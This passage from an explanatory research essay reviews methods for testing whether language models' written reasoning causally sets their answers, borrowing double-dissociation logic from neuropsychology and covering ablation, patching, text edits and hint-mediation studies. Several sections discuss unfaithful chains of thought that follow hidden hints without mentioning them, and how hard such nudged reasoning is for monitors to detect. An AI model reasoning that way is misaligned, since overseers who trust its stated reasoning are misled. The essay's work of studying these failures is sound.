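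For written reasoning, the simplest precaution is to keep the edited text consistent. Changing every copy of a number takes almost no effort and, in GPT-OSS-20B, raised the effect from 21.1% to 100%. Ideas expressed in prose are harder to edit consistently because the model can reword them. A larger edit also tests the influence of a step together with everything that repeats it, rather than the influence of the step alone.

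Resampling avoids unnatural text altogether, but it takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations. If the model writes the required sentence only once in a thousand attempts, the researcher needs about a thousand attempts to get one example. If the model never writes it, no on-policy version exists, and the researcher must use an off-policy edit and measure the disturbance it causes, for instance by comparing it with an equally unexpected sentence that has no bearing on the decision.

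## What a double dissociation adds, and what it cannot prove

A single dissociation, in which an intervention impairs one task and spares another, is hard to interpret because the impaired task may just be easier to disrupt, as with Lashley's mazes. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so we wouldn't conclude that the brain has a separate system for them.

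HM's case had the same weakness. Despite the memory loss, HM could repeat six digits in order, or five in reverse. As Davies explains, the leading theory of the 1960s held that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. On that theory, long-term memory needed everything short-term memory needed and something more, which HM had lost.

The theory also implied that nobody could lose short-term memory and still learn normally. But KF, a patient with a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material as well as a healthy person. Shallice's first reaction to the case was that it was "theoretically impossible". Together, HM and KF form a double dissociation, and psychologists began to favour theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

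### Teuber's remedy and what follows from it

Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes impaired the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, and Teuber pointed out that sight might just be more vulnerable to damage. The way to test this was to look for damage elsewhere in the brain that impaired touch and spared sight, which should not exist if sight were simply more vulnerable.

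Teuber thought a double dissociation would be "conclusive proof" that a function was specific to one place. Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically. Something narrower does follow, and Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, give a short proof of it. Suppose the scores on two tasks, *C* and *D*, both depend on a single quantity *p*, and that raising *p* never lowers either score. Now compare two interventions:

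1. If *C* is higher after intervention 1 than after intervention 2, then *p* must be higher after intervention 1.
2. If *D* is higher after intervention 2 than after intervention 1, then *p* must be higher after intervention 2.
3. Both cannot be true, so *C* and *D* do not both depend on *p* alone.

The proof rules out every explanation in which the interventions differ only in how much damage they do and the tasks differ only in how much damage they can take. It doesn't rule out a system with two such quantities, even if both tasks use both of them. It also assumes that the differences are real, not noise, and that more of *p* never worsens performance. The last assumption can fail in language models, where Rushing and Nanda found that removing an attention head sometimes raised the score of the correct token.

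### Resource artefacts

Two tasks can draw on the same resource in different ways, so that losing some of it affects them differently. Shallice called the resulting pattern a resource artefact, and it can look like a double dissociation. In this made-up example, the figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 95% | 60% |
| Severe damage | 10% | 30% |

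Patients with mild damage score higher on Task I than on Task II, and the reverse is true for patients with severe damage. But the severely damaged patients score lower than the mildly damaged ones on both tasks, so one resource is enough to explain these scores. Task I scores hold up under mild damage and then drop sharply, while Task II scores decline steadily.

The proof requires comparing the two interventions on each task. One must harm Task I more than the other does, and harm Task II less. Davies notes that it isn't quite enough for each patient to be normal on one task and impaired on the other, because the two patients' scores on a task could fall just on either side of the boundary between normal and impaired, and hardly differ.

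### Does it show separate modules?

Neuropsychologists have often used double dissociations to argue that the healthy mind has a separate module for each task. The best-known objection comes from a 1995 experiment in which David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes the human cases behind the experiment. One patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. This might suggest that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

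Plaut's network learned to map the spellings of 40 words to their meanings, and those meanings to pronunciations. Connections from the letters produced a rough version of a word's meaning, which a loop of "clean-up" units then adjusted until it settled on the exact one. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, and those features tended to occur together, so the loop could use some of them to restore others. It could therefore often recover a concrete word's meaning even when the rough version was poor. The loop helped less with abstract words, so they depended more on an accurate rough version.

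When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letters, the network became much worse at processing abstract words and less so at concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections into the clean-up units impaired its processing of concrete words more. Yet every connection took part in processing both kinds of word, so the network had no separate module for either.

The network did have two parts with different jobs, however, and the opposite deficits were evidence of that. Naming the parts after the experimenter's categories would be a mistake. Bullinaria thinks the dispute over Plaut's result is mostly about what "module" means.

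In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan impaired a single network before it learned the past tenses of verbs, rather than afterwards, and obtained opposite deficits. With 80% of its connections missing, it learned 75% of regular verbs but only 22% of exceptions. When they hid the regular ending from it 60% of the time, it learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions. Researchers who intervene on a language model by training it further may likewise be changing what the model learns, not just damaging a route it already had.

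Two tasks that use exactly the same parts can still show a double dissociation if they have different backups. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) imagines someone who normally stands up and uses their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If their right hand is injured, they can pick fruit with their left hand but can't write. If their legs are injured, they can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The same could happen in a language model.

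### Chance, and the size of the network

Juola and Plunkett argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) that some double dissociations are just the two ends of a bell curve. If researchers randomly damage many copies of a single-route network, a few will happen to become much worse at one task, and a few others much worse at the other.

Davies describes a larger test that Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow published in 2006. They trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged 13,720 copies of it, removing a random 1% of the connections each time. They counted a skill as intact if it stayed at 95% or more of its original level, and as impaired if it fell to 50% or less. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 copies, and the reverse was true in one.

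Two copies picked at random therefore have about a 1.3 in a million chance of forming a double dissociation. But 13,720 copies make about 94 million pairs, and 126 of them are double dissociations. Someone who published only one of those 126 pairs would seem to have strong evidence for two separate systems.

Bullinaria and Nick Chater had argued in 1995 that double dissociations of this kind come from using networks that are too small. In a small network, one unit can have so much influence that it acts as a module. When they enlarged their networks and spread the work over more units, the double dissociations disappeared. Only a single dissociation remained, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria later found that avoiding the problem may take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs.

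Bullinaria also found an exception in a network that spread its work widely. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often in training as regular ones, they could be more or less robust than the regular items, depending on the amount of damage. Comparing the removal of whole units with the removal of single connections could then produce a true crossover. This required a careful balance between frequency and regularity, but Bullinaria points out that real languages have a similar balance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

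Today's language models, despite their size, can still show such effects if any single part contributes a large share of the result. Ahmad and colleagues found that changing one or two neurons could halve a model's margin between "true" and "false", so a part of a very large model can still behave like a unit in a small network.

### Davies's reply

Davies accepts that all these networks are possible explanations of a double dissociation, but denies that they undermine neuropsychology. Scientists never deduce a theory from their data. They infer the best available explanation, and a double dissociation can make one explanation more probable than it was without proving it. In symbols,

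P(two routes | pattern) / P(one route | pattern) = [P(pattern | two routes) / P(pattern | one route)] × [P(two routes) / P(one route)]

Suppose a double dissociation is ten times as probable with two routes as with one, but earlier evidence favoured a single route by 20 to 1. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of a single route, so the two-route conclusion is still probably false even though the double dissociation was good evidence for it.

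This approach seems right, but it is hard to estimate how probable the pattern would be with one route. Plunkett and Bandelow's network helps because it shows how often random damage produces each deficit. They also noted that one deficit was over a hundred times rarer than the other, whereas damage to two separate routes might be expected to produce more equal numbers. Researchers who damage a language model should therefore report the results of all the damage they tried, not only the most striking pair.

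Teuber's definition of a double dissociation required the two patients to have lesions in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition, but Davies argues that separate locations can make a double dissociation more convincing. In a language model, the experimenter always knows where the damage is.

### A two-by-two test of written reasoning

A double dissociation can test whether a model reaches its answers through its chain of thought (the written route) or without it (the unwritten route). The test requires two tasks and two interventions. The question-only control can identify one task that needs written steps and one that the model can answer without them.

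*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) suggests suitable tasks. It compares logic problems that use familiar operators, which models seem to apply immediately, with problems that use made-up ones such as BLIF and TARN, which seem to need explicit reasoning. Models reached about the same accuracy on both but used 2.4 times as many tokens for the made-up operators. The similar accuracy makes it less likely that one task is simply harder. But token count is only indirect evidence of whether models need explicit reasoning for a task, so the control is still necessary.

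One intervention corrupts the written steps, changing every copy of a number. The other disables the internal route, for example by ablating the components that carry the answer when the model responds immediately. In the following invented results, the model gets 95% of both tasks right when nobody intervenes:

| Result | Text corrupted: task needing steps | Text corrupted: immediate task | Route disabled: task needing steps | Route disabled: immediate task |
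|---|---|---|---|---|
| True crossover | 20% | 93% | 90% | 30% |
| Single dissociation | 20% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Unequal damage | 60% | 85% | 15% | 40% |
| False crossover | 50% | 80% | 25% | 10% |
| Text used for both tasks | 20% | 35% | 92% | 93% |
| Crossover in selected cases | 30% | 90% | 88% | 35% |
| Same interventions on new problems | 62% | 66% | 64% | 61% |

In a true crossover, corrupting the reasoning text does more harm to the task that needs steps, and ablating the internal components does more harm to the task that can be answered immediately. Neither task difficulty nor the amount of damage can explain this pattern. If it holds on new problems, the best explanation is probably that the task that needs steps relies mainly on the text and the immediate task relies mainly on the ablated components.

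In the single dissociation, the task that needs steps may just be more fragile. Disabling the internal route did nothing, perhaps because the experimenter ablated the wrong components or because others compensated. In the unequal-damage case, disabling the route hurt both tasks more, but it may have been the stronger intervention. The false crossover has the same explanation, although each intervention seems to single out a different task. Running both interventions at several strengths would help show whether a stronger or weaker version of one could reproduce the effects of the other.

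If corrupting the text harms both tasks, the text influences answers even where the model could do without it.

Selecting extreme cases is an especially serious problem in language models because experimenters can easily try many ablations. Suppose a thousand different ablations each leave a model with a true accuracy of 50% on both tasks, and the experimenter tests each ablation on 50 problems per task. The gap between the two scores then has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the largest gap in a given direction will typically be about 32 points by chance alone. Applied here, the remedy Bürger and colleagues used is to choose the ablation on one set of problems and measure its effect on another.

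Even a true crossover would not show that the two routes share no parts. The internal components might normally help with both tasks, while the written steps serve as a backup in only one, as in Chater's fruit picker example. A crossover also would not show that the written reasoning is faithful.

The crossover also wouldn't show which route the model uses for another task, such as deciding on a bank transfer. But an experimenter could apply the same two interventions to that decision and see which of the two known tasks it resembles. If corrupting the text changes the decision and disabling the internal route does not, the decision probably depends on the text. If neither intervention changes it, either route may be enough alone, and the experimenter would have to apply both interventions together to test that.

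### Do damaged language models get aphasia?

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Some papers, including *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), have claimed that damaging a language model can reproduce such types. If damage to different parts of a model reliably produced different types, that would be a double dissociation much like the human one.

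Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested this claim on five models with about a billion weights each. They damaged seven kinds of component one at a time, four in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They used five levels of severity, from no damage to setting all of a component's weights in a layer to zero. Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia, along with 6,000 samples from people with and without the condition.

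Damaging the two mechanisms did produce different mixtures of symptoms. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and the sounds of words. The difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared outputs with similar numbers of symptoms, so the amount of damage probably doesn't fully explain it, although they acknowledge that they could not match severity perfectly. But the differences were small. Feed-forward damage raised unclear meaning more than any other symptom, yet only to 2.2 percentage points above the average for all damaged outputs, which is far from losing one ability while keeping another.

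The resemblance to human aphasia was weak:

| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

In a smaller set labelled by speech-language specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of 255 model texts did. When Roll and colleagues searched, they still found some damage that looked more like one human type than another. They conclude that these partial matches are real but the differences are much larger.

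*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when researchers search for a particular deficit, the one they find may not appear on other prompts. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise types of aphasia, then had a program remove attention heads from a model until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, prompt and target. But when they gave the models with Broca-like or Wernicke-like damage other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers was of the intended type, although the damage still harmed the models' language in general. The specific type seems to have been limited to the one answer used in the search, much like the crossover in selected cases in the invented table. The lesions for the two types also overlapped, typically sharing 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion.

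The same researchers had more success adding to the models' activity than removing heads. They computed the average difference between a model's activity when reading patients' speech and when reading healthy people's speech, then added it while the model answered new prompts. When they aimed for Broca's aphasia, experts labeled 44 of 76 answers Broca-like and 9 Wernicke-like. When they aimed for Wernicke's, experts labeled 13 of 77 answers Broca-like and 44 Wernicke-like. Because the prompts were new, selection can't easily explain this crossover. However, each expert gave an answer only one label, so more answers of one type leave fewer of the other. The experiment also shows only that a model can produce both kinds of speech, and doesn't show that it needs different parts to avoid them.

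### Memory, reasoning and written steps

Other studies come closer to reasoning. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that some changes to a model's weights impaired its arithmetic and its recall of facts, while logical reasoning stayed around its original level. This is a single dissociation, and arithmetic may simply be easier to disrupt. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a dissociation in both directions, in which removing two attention heads mainly harmed the model's reasoning, while removing two others mainly harmed its recall of memorised answers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language and different kinds of reasoning rely on largely distinct sets of neurons. These results make it more plausible that models have separable routes, but none separates a written route from an unwritten one.

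Two studies removed attention heads from models both with and without written reasoning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), removing the selected heads harmed answers in both conditions. Models reasoning step by step sometimes never wrote "The answer is", and models answering directly sometimes copied a number from the question. Neuropsychologists call this shared impairment an association. The heads may be part of both ways of answering, or they may do something that both require, such as processing the question.

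*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) separately tested models with reasoning on and off as they counted or retrieved items from long texts. The undamaged models scored between 69% and 100% with reasoning on. With it off, they scored between 13% and 29%, which left little room for damage to lower their scores further. One test also measured whether the model found the next item, while the other measured whether its final answer was right. The paper warns against comparing the two tests directly, so they can't count as the two halves of a double dissociation.

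A different approach is to estimate the unwritten route from the effect of the written one. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) compares how much a model's performance drops when researchers intervene at the tokens of its chain of thought and at a set of control tokens:

index = (drop at chain − drop at control) / (drop at chain + drop at control)

The "bypass" score is one minus this index. For example, hypothetical drops of 30 and 10 percentage points make both the index and the bypass score 0.5. But if both drops are tiny, the index is set to zero and the bypass score becomes 1. An intervention that fails for any reason, including redundancy, is therefore scored as a complete bypass. Showing that a bypass exists would require disabling the supposed bypass itself.

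### The closest case so far

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) come closest to the required result in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They gave small models a text that stated an object's colour, together with a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. The models could then report the colour or apply the rule.

Steele and colleagues searched the model's activity for a few directions that controlled the reported colour, and separately for directions that controlled the recipient. They then replaced the activity along each set with activity from another example and recorded how often each answer changed:

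| Directions chosen to control | Qwen2.5-3B: colour changed | Qwen2.5-3B: recipient changed | Falcon3-3B: colour changed | Falcon3-3B: recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

The 100% figures show that the search worked on new examples, but the search was designed to produce them, so the other figures are more informative. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing the colour that the model reported never changed the recipient, even though the recipient depends on the colour. The separation was much less clean in Falcon3-3B. A third model could not apply the rule, so it gave no evidence either way. Each figure comes from a single run of the search, and Makelov and colleagues showed that directions found in this way can act through a dormant pathway.

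Steele and colleagues suggest that this is how a model's stated reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer. The experiment shows that a model can report one value while using another, which would make such a difference possible. But the models wrote no chain of thought, and naming a colour is very different from giving a reason.

No one appears to have published a full double dissociation for stated reasoning, with one intervention on the text and another on an internal route, both tested on the same two tasks. One obstacle is finding an unwritten route that researchers can be sure the model uses. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* offers a possible solution by training a model to use one. Its training examples pair each question with reasoning about an unrelated task, followed by the right answer. For instance, the model might write about calendar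 dates and then correctly answer a question about a pattern of binary digits. If the trained model answers well, corrupting its text should barely affect its answers. An experimenter could use such a model to check that an ablation disables an unwritten route before trying it on an ordinary model.

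## Designs that test whether the content of the reasoning sets the outcome

A double dissociation can show that a task depends on written reasoning, but not what the reasoning contributes. The songbird experiments raised the same problem about brain regions. A region can be instructive, meaning it supplies essential information, or merely permissive. Quintana and colleagues suggest that a permissive region might just send steady signals that keep another region sensitive enough to perform the task.

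Written reasoning could play either role. The tokens might give the model room to compute, whatever they say, as filler does for some newer models, or the model might use what they say. Deleting the reasoning does harm in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter can put different content in its place and predict the new answer. For the written 604 in 204 + 443, the predictions are:

| Role of the written 604 | Delete it | Replace it with 404 |
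|---|---|---|
| Instructive | The answer suffers | 447 |
| Permissive | The answer suffers | 647 |
| Idle | 647 | 647 |

Both edits are necessary because researchers can't distinguish a permissive step from an idle one using replacement alone. The table also relies on the assumptions that the model has no other way to reach the answer and that it accepts the altered number as correct. GPT-OSS-20B often did not accept the altered number.

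Experimenters can rarely write a chosen message into an animal's brain this way, so Quintana and colleagues had to infer the visual cortex's role from how mice responded to different schedules of silencing.

### Patching with a predicted answer

Activation patching is the usual name for replacing internal activity with activity from another run. The problems that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used for it work like this example, with invented names:

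- The prompt states that the tov of Brin is Kelm, that the sarp of Kelm is Dovu, and that the sarp of Plaf is Renk.
- The question asks for the sarp of the tov of Brin. The model writes "Kelm" as its first step and "Dovu" as its second, and answers Dovu.
- In a second version of the prompt, the tov of Brin is Plaf, so the model writes "Plaf" as its first step.
- The experimenters rerun the first version, but replace the activity at "Kelm" with the activity from "Plaf".

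If the model uses the content of its first step, it should now answer Renk. A patch that only disrupts the model might produce a wrong answer, but is unlikely to produce Renk. The model also can't answer from memory, because the names are made up.

They wrote 250 problems, 50 for each length from two to six steps. Qwen3-4B solved 224 of them in the required format. Of 851 patches at layer 8 of the model's 36 layers, 76.9% succeeded, compared with 11.3% at random positions. Patches at layer 4 succeeded slightly more often (78.3%), but patching that early is closer to simply swapping the word. By layer 20, patches had no effect, presumably because the relevant information had already passed to later tokens.

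The patches therefore show that the steps are usually instructive, which a fall in accuracy could not have shown. But when the last step is edited, the predicted answer is the inserted name, so the model only has to copy it. These cases, one per problem, make up a quarter of the 1,000 edits. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report results by the length of the chain, not by the position of the edited step. Leaving out the last steps would better measure how often the model reasons from a name it has written.

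### Does text editing overstate the effect?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the text, changing the written "Kelm" to "Plaf", and let the model continue. It gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. On matched cases, 111 edits worked only in the text and 14 worked only as patches. They conclude that text editing overstates by 11.4 percentage points how much the steps determine the answer.

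That conclusion assumes that patching is the correct measure, but the paper's own positive control gives a reason to doubt this, since it succeeded only 83% of the time. The paper calls this 83% an upper bound on what a patch could achieve and says that patching a step reaches about 96% of it, though 76.9 out of 83 is closer to 93%. Text editing scored higher than the bound, so the bound must be a limit of the patching method rather than of the model's reliance on its steps.

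Two features of the patching could plausibly explain the limit. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, while a text edit changes the name at every layer. The experimenters also had to cut the patch short when the two names had different numbers of tokens, so it sometimes carried only part of a name.

The two edits also differ in the text the model reads. After a text edit, the written step has Plaf where the prompt has Kelm, while a patch leaves Kelm in the text. Written reasoning can influence later tokens only if the model reads it, so a text edit is still a fair test even if, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane worry, the model might change its answer only because it rereads its altered text. The 88.2% is a reasonable measure of how often the written name sets the answer, and the 76.9% is a reasonable measure of something different,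 how often the activity at that name in the middle layers sets it.

The gap between text editing and patching was 20.2 points for two-step problems and 6.6 points for six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane read this as a warning that text editing misleads most on easy problems, where the reasoning looks most fluent. However, patching's success rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length, so the gap narrowed mainly because text editing worked less often on longer problems. Text editing may have come close to 100% on two-step problems, where half of the edits are to the last step, while patching had a lower limit.

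The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave different results. It solved only 120 of the problems, and its patching rate fell from 68.4% at two steps to 29.7% at six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane think its steps become mere narration as the problems get longer. But its rate under text editing was at most 19 points higher, so at six steps even a visible change to the text produced the predicted answer less than half the time. The model may have ignored the altered name, or it may have used the name and then made a mistake, since an edit to the first of six steps leaves five more lookups. A test that accepts only one answer counts both as failures. Reporting how often the original answer survived at each length would help distinguish these cases.

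Even with this weakness, a predicted answer is a great advantage, as a comparison with *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) shows. Khanzadeh used one model to reverse the logic of the first step in another model's reasoning, then had the second model continue from the altered step. He measured how similar the new answer was to the original and counted an unchanged answer as a violation of faithfulness. The violation rate was 96% for science questions, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the model still gave essentially its original answer.

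This doesn't prove that the reasoning is theatre, as Khanzadeh claims, because a model that knows the science can reject a false first step and reason correctly from there. Khanzadeh observes that models often did so. The test has no question-only control to identify what the models already knew. It also has no predicted answer, so even the changed answers don't show that a model reasoned from the altered step.

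### Effects through the text and around it

The tests above change the reasoning itself. Often, though, the suspected cause is something in the prompt, such as a hint or an instruction from a website, and the question is how much of its effect passes through the reasoning. Mediation analysis divides the cause's total effect into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate step (here, the reasoning), and a direct part, which does not.

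Suppose a hint in the prompt says that the answer is B. Let *q* be the question without the hint and *q*′ the question with it. Let *r* be reasoning that the model wrote without the hint, and *r*′ reasoning that it wrote with it. Then

total effect = P(B | *q*′, *r*′) − P(B | *q*, *r*)

direct effect = P(B | *q*′, *r*) − P(B | *q*, *r*)

indirect effect = P(B | *q*, *r*′) − P(B | *q*, *r*)

For the direct effect, the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the reasoning from the run without it. For the indirect effect, the prompt has no hint, so the hint can reach the answer only through the reasoning. With invented figures, the probability of answering B might be:

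| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Question without the hint** | 10% | 40% |
| **Question with the hint** | 25% | 80% |

The total effect is 70 percentage points, the direct effect is 15, and the indirect effect is 30. The remaining 25 points are an interaction, which appears only when the hint is in both places. Perhaps the biased reasoning leaves the model undecided, and the hint then determines its answer.

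Because of the interaction, no single percentage gives the share of the effect that passes through the text. Starting from the run with no hint, changing the reasoning adds 30 points, or 43% of the total effect. Starting from the run with the hint, changing the reasoning back removes 55 points, or 79%. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting all four figures. The thyroid experiment measured the direct effect by restoring the patient's sex to the record while keeping the chain fixed.

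Zaman and Srivastava applied these formulas to chains that had followed a hint without mentioning it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Which effect was larger depended on the kind of hint. The direct effect was usually larger when hidden formatting gave the answer outright, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a blatant hint lets the model settle on an answer first and then justify it, while a subtle hint has to affect the answer through the reasoning.

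For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the hidden formatting was negative, meaning that reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning may suppress the hint's influence. If so, the reasoning favored another answer and the hint overrode it, which would be a clear case of a hint affecting the answer by a route other than the written reasoning.

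A positive indirect effect does not by itself show that the reasoning determined the answer. The hint might fix a model's answer as B before the model writes an empty justification ending with "so the answer is B". Moving that chain to a prompt without the hint would make B much more likely, because the model could copy the last line. The hint's influence would have passed through the text, but the reasoning before the last line would have contributed nothing. This is the answer-line confound again, and swapping whole chains cannot detect it.

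### Moving hinted reasoning a sentence at a time

Macar and colleagues used a finer version of this design. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked a reasoning chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

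They then cut the chain after its first sentence, placed the fragment after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue 100 times. They did the same after the second sentence, the third, and so on. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an informal account of the experiment, gives a hypothetical example. If the model picks the wrong answer 10% of the time with no transplanted text, and 30% of the time after the first 8 sentences of a 30-sentence chain, those 8 sentences have raised the chance of the wrong answer by 20 percentage points.

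As the fragments grew longer, the hinted answer became more common, usually gradually. If the model had just been copying a final line, the rise would have been a jump at the end. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint slightly biases many small decisions in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall or whether to recheck a step. They consider this real but biased reasoning, rather than a justification for an answer already chosen.

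The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the experiment used only chains that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose a model with no hint answers B in 10% of runs. If an experimenter takes the runs that ended in B, cuts them off after each sentence and has the model continue from there, the rate of B will climb from about 10% to nearly 100% on average. The early sentences of those runs happened to make B more likely, and the later ones made it nearly certain. The rise would look much the same even though no hint was involved.

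The experiment shows that in these chains the text alone could lead the model to the wrong answer. The researchers could show what the hint contributed by transplanting chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint and comparing the curves. They could estimate the average indirect effect by transplanting randomly chosen hinted chains, including those that did not end in the hinted answer.

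Other results link the hint to the text more directly. Across all the chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint, so the hint seems to have discouraged the model from reconsidering. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* also reports that the sentences that most raised the rate of the hinted answer tended to be ones the hint had made more likely. The nudging account predicts this pattern, and selecting chains by their endings wouldn't obviously produce it.

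If the account is right, there is little in the reasoning for a monitor to detect. In informal tests, leading models often accepted the flawed reasoning when asked to look for errors, even though they could easily answer the questions themselves. A simple classifier that counted words was 65% to 75% accurate at distinguishing reasoning written with a hint from reasoning written without one, where guessing would presumably give about 50%.

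### Reasoning that steers a car

In most of these experiments, the model's answer is a word or a multiple-choice letter. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead tested models that turn camera images into driving decisions. In one task, the model navigated an underground car park, for example by choosing to turn left towards the lifts. In the other, it plotted five points on a path towards a target, such as a parked car. The model wrote its reasoning before giving the decision or path.

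The researchers edited the reasoning in two ways and left the image unchanged. One edit replaced all of the reasoning with a fixed text, which in the car park always ended in a right turn. The other kept the model's own text but reversed its direction words, so that "turn left" became "turn right". The F1 score combines the share of the model's decisions that were right with the share of the right decisions that it found.

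| Reasoning | Car park: F1 score | Path: average error |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Direction words reversed | 16.80% | 1.88 m |
| Fixed wrong text | 11.84% | 2.00 m |

Reversing the stated direction made the decisions in the car park much worse but hardly affected the plotted paths. The reasoning about paths contained fewer direction words, so there was less to reverse. But replacing all of that reasoning with the fixed text added only 17 centimetres to the error. The fixed text was an instruction to steer forward and to the right, which may often have been correct, but the simplest explanation is that the model plotted its path mainly from the image.

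A separate measure supports this. When Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with blank padding, the log-probability of the correct decision in the car park fell by 1.81 on average, or a factor of about six in probability. For paths, it fell by 0.09, or a factor of about 1.1.

They argue that the reversed words rule out simple copying, because the rest of the reasoning still fitted the scene. But the reversed words seem more likely to reveal copying. One edited text says that, "based on the left-turn elevator sign", the decision is to turn right. This conclusion contradicts the sign, so a model that turns right is probably copying the conclusion. Garcia's conflicting-answer test works the same way, though this version is set in a car park. The model had also been trained on examples in which the answer repeated the decision at the end of the reasoning.

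The scores also don't show how many decisions changed to the reversed direction. A fall in F1 shows only that the model made fewer correct decisions. Counting how often "turn left" became "turn right" would have tested a predicted outcome, with almost no extra work.

When the model wrote its reasoning first, the direction it wrote strongly influenced its decision, but the task did not require written reasoning. A version trained to decide without any reasoning scored 73.49%, and one trained to decide first and explain afterwards scored 74.50%.

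Training also changed how much the model used its written reasoning. Lin and colleagues trained another version on a mixture of both orders. When it reasoned first, it scored 71.71%, almost the same as the original, but replacing its reasoning with padding lowered the log-probability by only 0.31, compared with 1.81 for the original. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore rely on their reasoning to very different degrees, and only an intervention would reveal the difference.

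### When agreement between methods counts

Since every method has flaws, researchers can use several and check whether the results agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods can go wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a test gives a positive result in 80% of cases where the content of a step sets the outcome, and in 20% of cases where it doesn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the content sets the outcome by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, a positive result from it multiplies the odds by 4 again, for a combined factor of 16. But if the second test is wrong in exactly the same cases as the first, the combined factor stays at 4.

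One such shared flaw is that the model may copy an answer stated in its reasoning. Copying could produce a positive result when experimenters swap whole chains, reverse a direction word or patch the last step of a lookup problem, so positive results from all three tests might amount to only one piece of evidence. Repeating each test without the lines that state the answer would remove this flaw.

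Methods can also share a flaw in how they select cases. Like the unlearning experiments, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* uses only questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. If both methods found that written steps matter little, that could be because both left out the questions on which the chain changes the answer.

Quintana and colleagues found that mice became worse at detecting faint patterns when their primary visual cortex was removed, and also when it was briefly silenced with light. Both methods suddenly deprive other regions of their usual input, so both would cause a deficit even if the visual cortex were only permissive. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that it does more. The lesions also led to the loss of many cells in the visual part of the thalamus, which is connected to the cortex. Removing an area that handles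 touch had a much smaller effect, which ruled out the surgery itself as the main cause but not the loss of input. Only the third stage of silencing, after the mice had learned to manage without the visual cortex, addressed that possibility.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. A text edit can create a visible contradiction, which may lead the model to give the altered words less weight. A patch leaves the text consistent but may push the model's internal activity outside its normal range or activate a normally dormant pathway. Resampling avoids these problems, but the experimenter has to select the runs in which the model happened to write the required content. If all three methods move the answer to the same predicted value, none of these flaws alone can explain the result. A graded response to partial doses of the signal would add support.

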